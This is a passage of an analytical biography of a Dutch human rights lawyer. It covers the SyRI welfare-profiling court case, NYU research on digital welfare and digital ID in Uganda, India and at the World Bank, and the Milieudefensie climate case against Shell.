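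Van Veen attributed much of the success to a change in the campaign. The case began as a fairly conventional privacy action. The union then drew attention to harsher attitudes towards people on benefits and campaigned in two poor neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, and the UN brief added the issues of poverty and social security. Press coverage rose sharply in the summer of 2019 and again after the brief appeared. During the local campaign, after protests by residents, the mayor of Rotterdam stopped the project there over doubts about its legal basis, months before the court ruled.

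The brief's effect on the judgment is harder to show. Van Veen overstated what the judges did when he wrote that the court, referring to the brief, concluded that the targeting might lead to unjustified exclusion, discrimination and stigma. The words about exclusion and discrimination come from the Council of State, and the judges reported the stigma argument without adopting it. They could have reached the same result on the grounds of secrecy and missing safeguards alone. The brief probably did more for the case's public profile than for its legal outcome, though that is still a contribution in strategic litigation.

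Van Veen was "somewhat" disappointed that the court accepted the State's claim that detecting fraud was a pressing social need, though he recognised that the Convention gives governments some latitude here. His disappointment makes sense given his work with Alston, who had told governments to stop obsessing about fraud. The ruling limits how a government can look for fraud in poor areas but still allows it to make that search a priority.

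Leijten complained more broadly that privacy had overshadowed social rights. She explained that privacy was the easier claim to win because Dutch courts cannot review acts of parliament against the constitution and generally cannot apply international social rights directly. But the right to social security also requires transparency and non-discrimination, and social rights may come to look second-rate if lawyers always choose the more convenient right. Her criticism is fairer to the legal system than to the claimants, who needed to win their case.

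Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) argued in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* that the judges risked suggesting that discrimination has a technical solution, because they treated it as something the State could resolve with more transparency and better safeguards. They saw transparency mostly as a precondition for addressing the real question of whether it is justified to put people under suspicion in this way. They also noted that the court ignored the European Court of Human Rights' existing case law on welfare.

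The court never ruled on the brief's most distinctive argument, in which Alston had asked it to consider SyRI's effect on the right to social security.

### A strong precedent?

Van Veen predicted that the ruling would "set a strong precedent globally", according to Global Government Forum's *Automated welfare fraud detection system contravenes international law, Dutch court rules*, which cited the Guardian. Alston also said that the decision set "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow", according to the UN press release in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020).

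Legally, that was optimistic. The State decided not to appeal, which made the victory final but also meant that neither a higher Dutch court nor the European Court of Human Rights ever endorsed the reasoning. A district court's judgment can persuade courts in other countries but does not bind them, and this one depended heavily on how little the Dutch State had disclosed. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) concluded that the judgment's immediate effects were limited and that it said little about automated fraud detection in general. They still considered it an important reminder to policymakers that they must respect privacy and data protection.

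The Netherlands is the best test, and its record is discouraging. Soon after the judgment, the government sent parliament a bill on data processing by partnerships of public bodies (the WGS, from its Dutch initials), which critics called "Super SyRI". Appelman and colleagues described it as a general framework for sharing data and using automated systems. The version they examined covered financial fraud, money laundering, organised crime and complex health and safety cases, but ministers could add other fields by decree, including social welfare. The bill has since become law. The proposal was not purely a reaction to the ruling, as the Council of State had already advised against a framework law of this kind in 2019.

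Meanwhile, similar profiling continued without the SyRI name. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO's programme Argos, began with a freedom of information request to the city of Utrecht. The reporters found that authorities had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods across the country for data-driven profiling. The lists of risk indicators included single mothers who had given birth while receiving benefits, and people whose partner lived abroad. The same national steering group that had advised the minister on SyRI coordinated these projects.

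Lighthouse Reports concluded that the government had quietly kept using a slightly adapted SyRI. Some of the legal experts who agreed belonged to the coalition that had brought the case, so they were hardly impartial, but the documents show that the later system closely resembled SyRI. The judgment had also upheld the general power to share data, which left room for such a system. Carola Schouten, then the social affairs minister, responded by announcing an external review of the steering group's methods.

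According to Lighthouse Reports, the authorities also flagged suspicious addresses for these neighbourhood projects using a model from the childcare benefits scandal, which did far more than SyRI to turn Dutch opinion against risk profiling. The machine learning model was separate from SyRI and illegally treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The benefits authorities had relied on it in part when they falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. More than 20,000 parents suffered harms ranging from trauma to bankruptcy, and Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

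The scandal led the government to set up a State Commission against Discrimination and Racism. On 7 May 2026, one of its subcommittees went much further than the court had by calling on the government to end its current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who chaired the subcommittee with Linnet Taylor, told the University of Amsterdam in an interview that nobody had convincingly shown that profiling works, and that agencies defined success too narrowly as catching more fraudsters. He cited the student finance agency DUO, whose checks on grants for students living away from home had more often selected students with a migration background. If the government still wanted to profile people, it should first show that the method worked and did not discriminate.

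That last demand reverses the approach of the court, which had let the State go ahead without proving that SyRI worked. The commission's alternatives are random sampling and, where possible, checking everyone. Ghebreab said that, according to research, random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. This is probably too sweeping, since the British welfare department estimates that its own model is about three times as effective as random selection. But random checks have the advantage that they cannot single out a neighbourhood.

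The commission repeated its call in its final report on 8 June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). In a milder first official response, interior minister Pieter Heerma asked public bodies to volunteer for a test for discrimination risks in their work, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). Former members of the commission discussed both reports with a Dutch Senate committee on 29 September, according to Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). In mid-October Heerma was still updating parliament on the planning of the cabinet's response, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).

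## Directing the NYU project, and climate litigation since 2023

Van Veen founded the Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project in 2019 to study how digital government affects people who depend on the welfare state. He also hoped to bring digital rights groups together with organisations that work on poverty and social security. He wanted more alliances like the one between privacy campaigners and a trade union in the SyRI case.

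### The project and its interviews

Digital rights groups already knew something about welfare. While preparing his report to the General Assembly, Alston spent a day with 30 such groups from across Europe. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital rights are all human rights, not just civil and political*, they gave him many examples of new technology in public services, including risk scores for welfare fraud. Human rights organisations probably had more to learn. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Social rights disrupted* describes organisations that had never dealt much with technology and now had to change both what they worked on and how they worked.

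For the project, van Veen and his colleague Victoria Adelmant began Transformer States, a series of online interviews. Their first guest, on 30 September 2020, was Richard Pope, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *User-friendly Digital Government?*. Pope had been on the founding team of the Government Digital Service, the office that led the British government's move online, and had written *Universal Credit: Digital Welfare*.

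Two months later van Veen and Adelmant interviewed Eve Vincent, an anthropologist at Macquarie University, about Australia's Cashless Debit Card. The card restricted what people on benefits could buy with most of their money, to keep them from spending it on alcohol or gambling. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Digital Paternalism* explains that Vincent had studied how people lived with the card in Ceduna, South Australia, one of the first trial sites. The technology was an ordinary payment card, so better software would not have settled the question of how much control a government should have over poor people's spending.

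Interviews like these can show how a system works and what it is like to live under, but not how common a problem is. The project also published articles by other researchers. A 2021 article from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice was about Bolsa Família, a Brazilian programme that pays poor families who meet certain conditions. Its author observed that the state made data about the recipients available while its own use of the data became harder to see. The Dutch court had objected to much the same imbalance in SyRI.

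### Uganda

The research in Uganda came closest to what van Veen had set out to do. The NYU project wrote a joint report with the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER), which works on issues such as health and social security, and Unwanted Witness, a digital rights group. Uganda had introduced a national digital ID in 2014, and the three organisations studied what happened when people needed the ID to obtain public services.

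Some older people lost the Senior Citizens Grant, a cash payment from the state, because a machine could not match their fingerprints or because the register had their date of birth wrong. In its later work on the World Bank, the NYU project separated three functions of digital ID: establishing who someone is (identification), checking that a person is the one on record (authentication), and deciding what that person may receive (authorisation). A fingerprint that doesn't match is a failure of authentication, and a better scanner would help. It would not help an old woman whose birth date is wrong in the register, because she may be refused the grant as too young even when her fingerprint matches.

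A low error rate can also exclude some people entirely. Suppose a scanner wrongly rejects 2 per cent of attempts and each pensioner has to use it once a month. If the errors fell at random, about a fifth of pensioners would have at least one failure a year, and most could try again. But fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, so the errors could fall mostly on a few people whom the scanner rejects every month. They would never get their money unless an official could pay them some other way.

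The Ugandan findings are good evidence that digital ID can exclude people from benefits meant for them. They don't show how often this happens in other countries, or how many older people a paper system would have missed, since older people without a birth certificate also have trouble proving their age to a clerk.

Salima Namusobya, ISER's executive director, was the guest at the seventh Transformer States event on 29 September 2021. She discussed how organisations like hers had to adapt to digital government. Katelyn Cioffi, another member of the NYU project, co-hosted the event.

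### The World Bank and digital ID

By then the project had turned to the institutions that promote and fund such systems. In 2021, NYU researchers accused the World Bank of using rosy predictions to promote digital ID, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID programs are only as good as the planning*. They set out the full argument in *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?*, a report of more than 100 pages that the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice published in June 2022. Van Veen had once held a fellowship in the Bank's legal department.

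In 2017 the World Bank estimated that more than 1.1 billion people, over a third of them children, could not prove who they were, and so lacked access to services such as health care, education and banking. The Bank's *Inclusive and trusted digital ID can unlock opportunities* (2019) adds that proof of identity matters more as societies grow and public programmes become more formal. A village official may know everyone entitled to a payment, but a national ministry or a bank in another city does not. The Bank set up its Identification for Development initiative (ID4D) in 2014 to help governments build identification systems. Funding had grown to $1.5 billion by the time of the NYU report, according to Biometric Update's *‘Economic identity’* (2022).

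The NYU researchers objected to the kind of identification that the Bank and its partners were promoting, though they did not dispute that people need identification. The Bank's model drew heavily on Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, which gives each person a unique number and uses fingerprints or iris scans to check that nobody enrols twice. The researchers called the result a "transactional" or "economic" identity because it lets a person deal with a government office or a company but leaves aside the person's legal status.

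If a woman whose citizenship the authorities dispute registers her birth, officials have to record facts that bear on her nationality, and she gets a document she can use to claim it. An identity number based on her fingerprints shows that she is one person and the same person who enrolled. She may be able to open a bank account with it, but it doesn't establish whether she can vote or stay in the country. The researchers wanted governments to settle nationality as close to birth as possible, as human rights standards require, and complained that the new model postponed the decision.

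This is the report's best argument, but the separation also has an advantage. If a state must settle people's nationality before issuing them IDs, those with disputed claims may wait years. With an ID number that doesn't indicate citizenship, they could get a vaccination or a bank account in the meantime, depending on what the government later demands from people who have only the number.

Proponents of digital ID also say they care about legal identity. In its press release *The World Bank and co. may be paving a ‘Digital Road to Hell’* (2022), the center quoted Joseph Atick, the head of ID4Africa, a forum where African governments meet the companies that sell ID systems. He had said at a meeting that digital ID was no longer about identity alone, and listed payments, data sharing and digital signatures. But Biometric Update quoted another part of what he said at the opening of that meeting,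 where he said the goal also involved respect for people's rights, "including the right to have legal identity". The center's choice of quotation made him sound less concerned with rights than he had presented himself.

### The evidence against Aadhaar

The NYU researchers' most serious charge was that exclusion from India's Aadhaar ID system had "resulted in numerous starvation deaths", according to the long extracts in Naked Capitalism's *A Digital Road to Hell*. They credited scholars, journalists and civil society groups with uncovering the effects on poor people, and complained that hardly anyone else was monitoring those effects.

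If a family needs Aadhaar to collect subsidised food and the system does not recognise them, they go without the food, and a family with no savings may not survive that for long. The researchers also warned of "function creep", in which governments attach more and more services to a system they had designed for fewer. Someone whose scan fails can then lose food, health care and a pension at once. Governments can pressure people to enrol even where a scheme is formally voluntary. Van Veen had suspected this of Kenya's digital ID, Huduma Namba.

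It is harder to say how much of the harm digital ID causes. The researchers called their Indian evidence a "patchwork" and accepted that some of the damage comes from older poverty and exclusion rather than from the technology. The cases that campaigners and journalists have gathered also cannot show whether Aadhaar excludes more people than the ration cards and paper lists it replaced. That comparison matters a great deal to a government choosing between the two systems.

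The evidence for the benefits is no better. Supporters of Aadhaar regularly cited potential savings of more than $11 billion. Experts whom the NYU researchers consulted criticised the Bank's methods and said it had not invested enough in good impact studies or in comparing costs with benefits. Removing a name from a benefit list saves a government the same amount whether the name belonged to a fraudster or to a hungry person with worn fingerprints, so an estimate that doesn't separate the two may count some of the harm as a benefit.

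The researchers concluded that the clearest winners might be biometrics companies, which gain contracts, and governments that want more power to watch people and control migration. This is plausible but relies on the same limited evidence. If nobody has properly measured the benefits to poor people, they could be larger than critics think, or smaller.

### What the researchers asked for, and who they were

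The researchers asked governments and the Bank to slow down, make discussions about digital ID more public and take more care over safeguards. They wanted human rights organisations to form a broad coalition, and accepted that respect for rights might mean "not having a single national digital ID system at all". The press release called more bluntly for stopping dangerous systems altogether where necessary to protect human rights.

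Slowing down is a sensible demand when people would have to use the system to get food or pensions, since a family can't undo the harm of missing several months of either. The demand is less convincing where people have no identification and would lose nothing by enrolling. Delay can also harm them, and the researchers' strongest evidence comes from places where an ID had become a condition for getting something people already needed.

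More than 70 activists, academics and organisations then wrote to the World Bank asking for a review of its programmes, according to Privacy International's *Letter from global CSOs to the World Bank*. In September 2022 campaigners told the Bank to immediately stop any activity that promoted harmful models of digital ID. Scoop's *#WhyID* lists NYU researchers among those behind the letter.

The Bank does not appear to have replied publicly to the NYU report, but it had already acknowledged one of its main points. ID4D's 2018 annual report warned that people could lose access to critical services if biometric checks failed and there was no alternative, according to Biometric Update's *Reports weigh potential positive and negative social impacts of digital ID*. The Bank thought it could reduce this risk while it kept building, whereas the researchers wanted evidence and safeguards first. In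 2025 the Bank published a paper on "digital public infrastructure", a broader term for shared systems of this kind, as part of a drive to "move faster and think bigger", according to Biometric Update's *The World Bank showcases new white paper on DPI*. The Bank also promised that the transformation would be "safe and inclusive".

It is unclear which parts of the 2022 report Van Veen wrote, if any. The center published it under the project's name and credited "researchers at New York University" in the press release. A repost of a news article, *Paving The Road To Hell*, names him as an author of the report, but it also calls him a special advisor to the United Nations, which was never quite accurate and had been out of date for two years. He directed the project until that year, so he very probably helped write the report and must at least have supported it.

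### The project after van Veen

Adelmant took over as director. Her article on the failure of Verify, a British scheme that relied on private companies to confirm people's identities, is dated March 2021 but lists her as director (Adelmant, *Marketizing the digital state*, 2021). Van Veen was still director then, so the center probably updated her job title later.

The project has continued to work on his subjects. In 2024, with millions of Ugandan ID cards about to expire, it made five recommendations for the government's planned new system. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Seizing the opportunity to improve Uganda’s national digital ID system* treats the upgrade as a chance to correct earlier exclusions, a more practical position than the title of the 2022 report suggests. The project has also held an event on an algorithm that Jordan uses to decide which households are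 poor enough for cash support. One speaker argued there that any attempt to rank people from poorest to least poor will leave out some who need help, however good the technology. According to Kahn's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, she preferred support for everyone at vulnerable stages of life. This would avoid most of the errors, but it would either cost much more or give each person less from the same budget.

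### The case against Shell

Maastricht University calls van Veen "an attorney" in the case that Milieudefensie and several other organisations brought against Shell. They summoned Shell in April 2019 and won in the district court in 2021. Van Veen was running the NYU project then and didn't turn to environmental work until 2023, so he can't be credited with that win.

His role after 2023 is unclear. The lawyer best known for the case is Roger Cox of Paulussen Advocaten in Maastricht, who received an honorary doctorate for his climate work in January 2026, according to Maastricht University's *Lawsuits for love*. The front page of the written pleading for the Supreme Court hearing lists Cox, P.A. Fruytier and J.P. Jas, but not van Veen. This doesn't contradict the biography, because only specially admitted lawyers can represent a party in a civil case before the Dutch Supreme Court, and large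 cases involve more lawyers than the cover lists. The arguments below are therefore those of Milieudefensie's legal team, not his personally.

On 26 May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's annual CO2 emissions by 45 per cent from the 2019 level by the end of 2030 (de Groot 2022, *Petroleum and beyond*). The cut covered emissions from Shell's own operations and from customers burning its oil and gas. In November 2024 the court of appeal overturned the order. It confirmed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions but imposed no specific percentage, according to the law firm La Gro. Milieudefensie emphasises the duty, while Shell's *Klimaatzaak* (2026) emphasises that the court rejected all of Milieudefensie's claims.

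Shell also points to the court's finding that an order would not reduce global emissions, because other companies would take over its sales. That is true only if they replace all the fuel Shell stops selling. If Shell's lower sales avoided 100 tonnes of CO2 and competitors' extra sales added 90, global emissions would still fall by 10 tonnes. Shell says it is well on the way to halving emissions from its own operations by 2030, but most of the emissions at stake come from its customers.

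Milieudefensie appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. In their *Pleitnota*, Fruytier and Cox (2026) based the claim on Dutch liability law, which requires people and companies to take reasonable account of the interests of others. Judges decide what is reasonable partly by considering the danger someone creates, human rights and international guidelines. Fruytier and Cox argued that human rights require effective protection against dangerous climate change, that such protection is impossible unless the world uses far less oil and gas, and that a supplier as important as Shell must therefore cut its emissions.

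The last step is difficult because the European Court of Human Rights and the Dutch Supreme Court had recognised duties of states to protect people from climate change, and Shell is a company. Fruytier and Cox answered that multinationals operate in too many countries for any one government to regulate them, and can move when they dislike the rules, as Shell did when it moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022. That shows why a legal duty for companies would be useful, but not that one exists. The court of appeal's ruling that Shell already has such a duty supports their argument better.

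The harder dispute is over how much a company must cut its emissions. Fruytier and Cox cited a global need to cut emissions by at least 45 per cent by 2030, and guidelines that use a similar benchmark for companies. However, a court cannot determine what each company must do from a global average, since some can cut faster than others. Shell maintains that lawmakers rather than courts should set such limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

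The case bears on a weakness in van Veen's 2018 essay with Cath, the lack of human rights rules that bind companies. Milieudefensie's lawyers used human rights treaties and the UN Guiding Principles as evidence of what Dutch law already requires of a company. If this argument succeeds, a court can hold a company to human rights standards without a new law, but only where national liability law is as open as it is in the Netherlands.

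Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026) described the case as still before the Supreme Court in mid-October 2026. An advisory opinion from the court's Advocate General is expected in late 2026 or early 2027, and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). Even a complete win would then leave Shell less than four years to meet a 2030 target.

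Milieudefensie has already started a second case against Shell. In April 2026 it demanded that Shell stop opening new oil and gas fields and cut its emissions in stages between 2030 and 2050, according to Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*. Milieudefensie relies on the duty of care that the court of appeal recognised in the first case. Shell calls the new claim unrealistic and says it repeats arguments that the same court rejected.

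### The Maastricht lecture

Van Veen gave the Theo van Boven Lecture, "Environmental Apocalypse and Digital Doomsday", on 16 April 2025, five months after Milieudefensie's defeat on appeal. The title referred to both halves of his career. In the abstract he described climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution as a single planetary crisis. He was less concerned with an "AI apocalypse" than with a future in which a few states and large corporations control the technology "without real accountability". He and Cath had written something similar about AI and power in 2018.

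He observed that people were increasingly going to court over both threats, and asked whether litigation is a good response, why it would be, and what its risks are. The abstract does not answer these questions. He gave most weight to a fourth question, about the precise role human rights should play.
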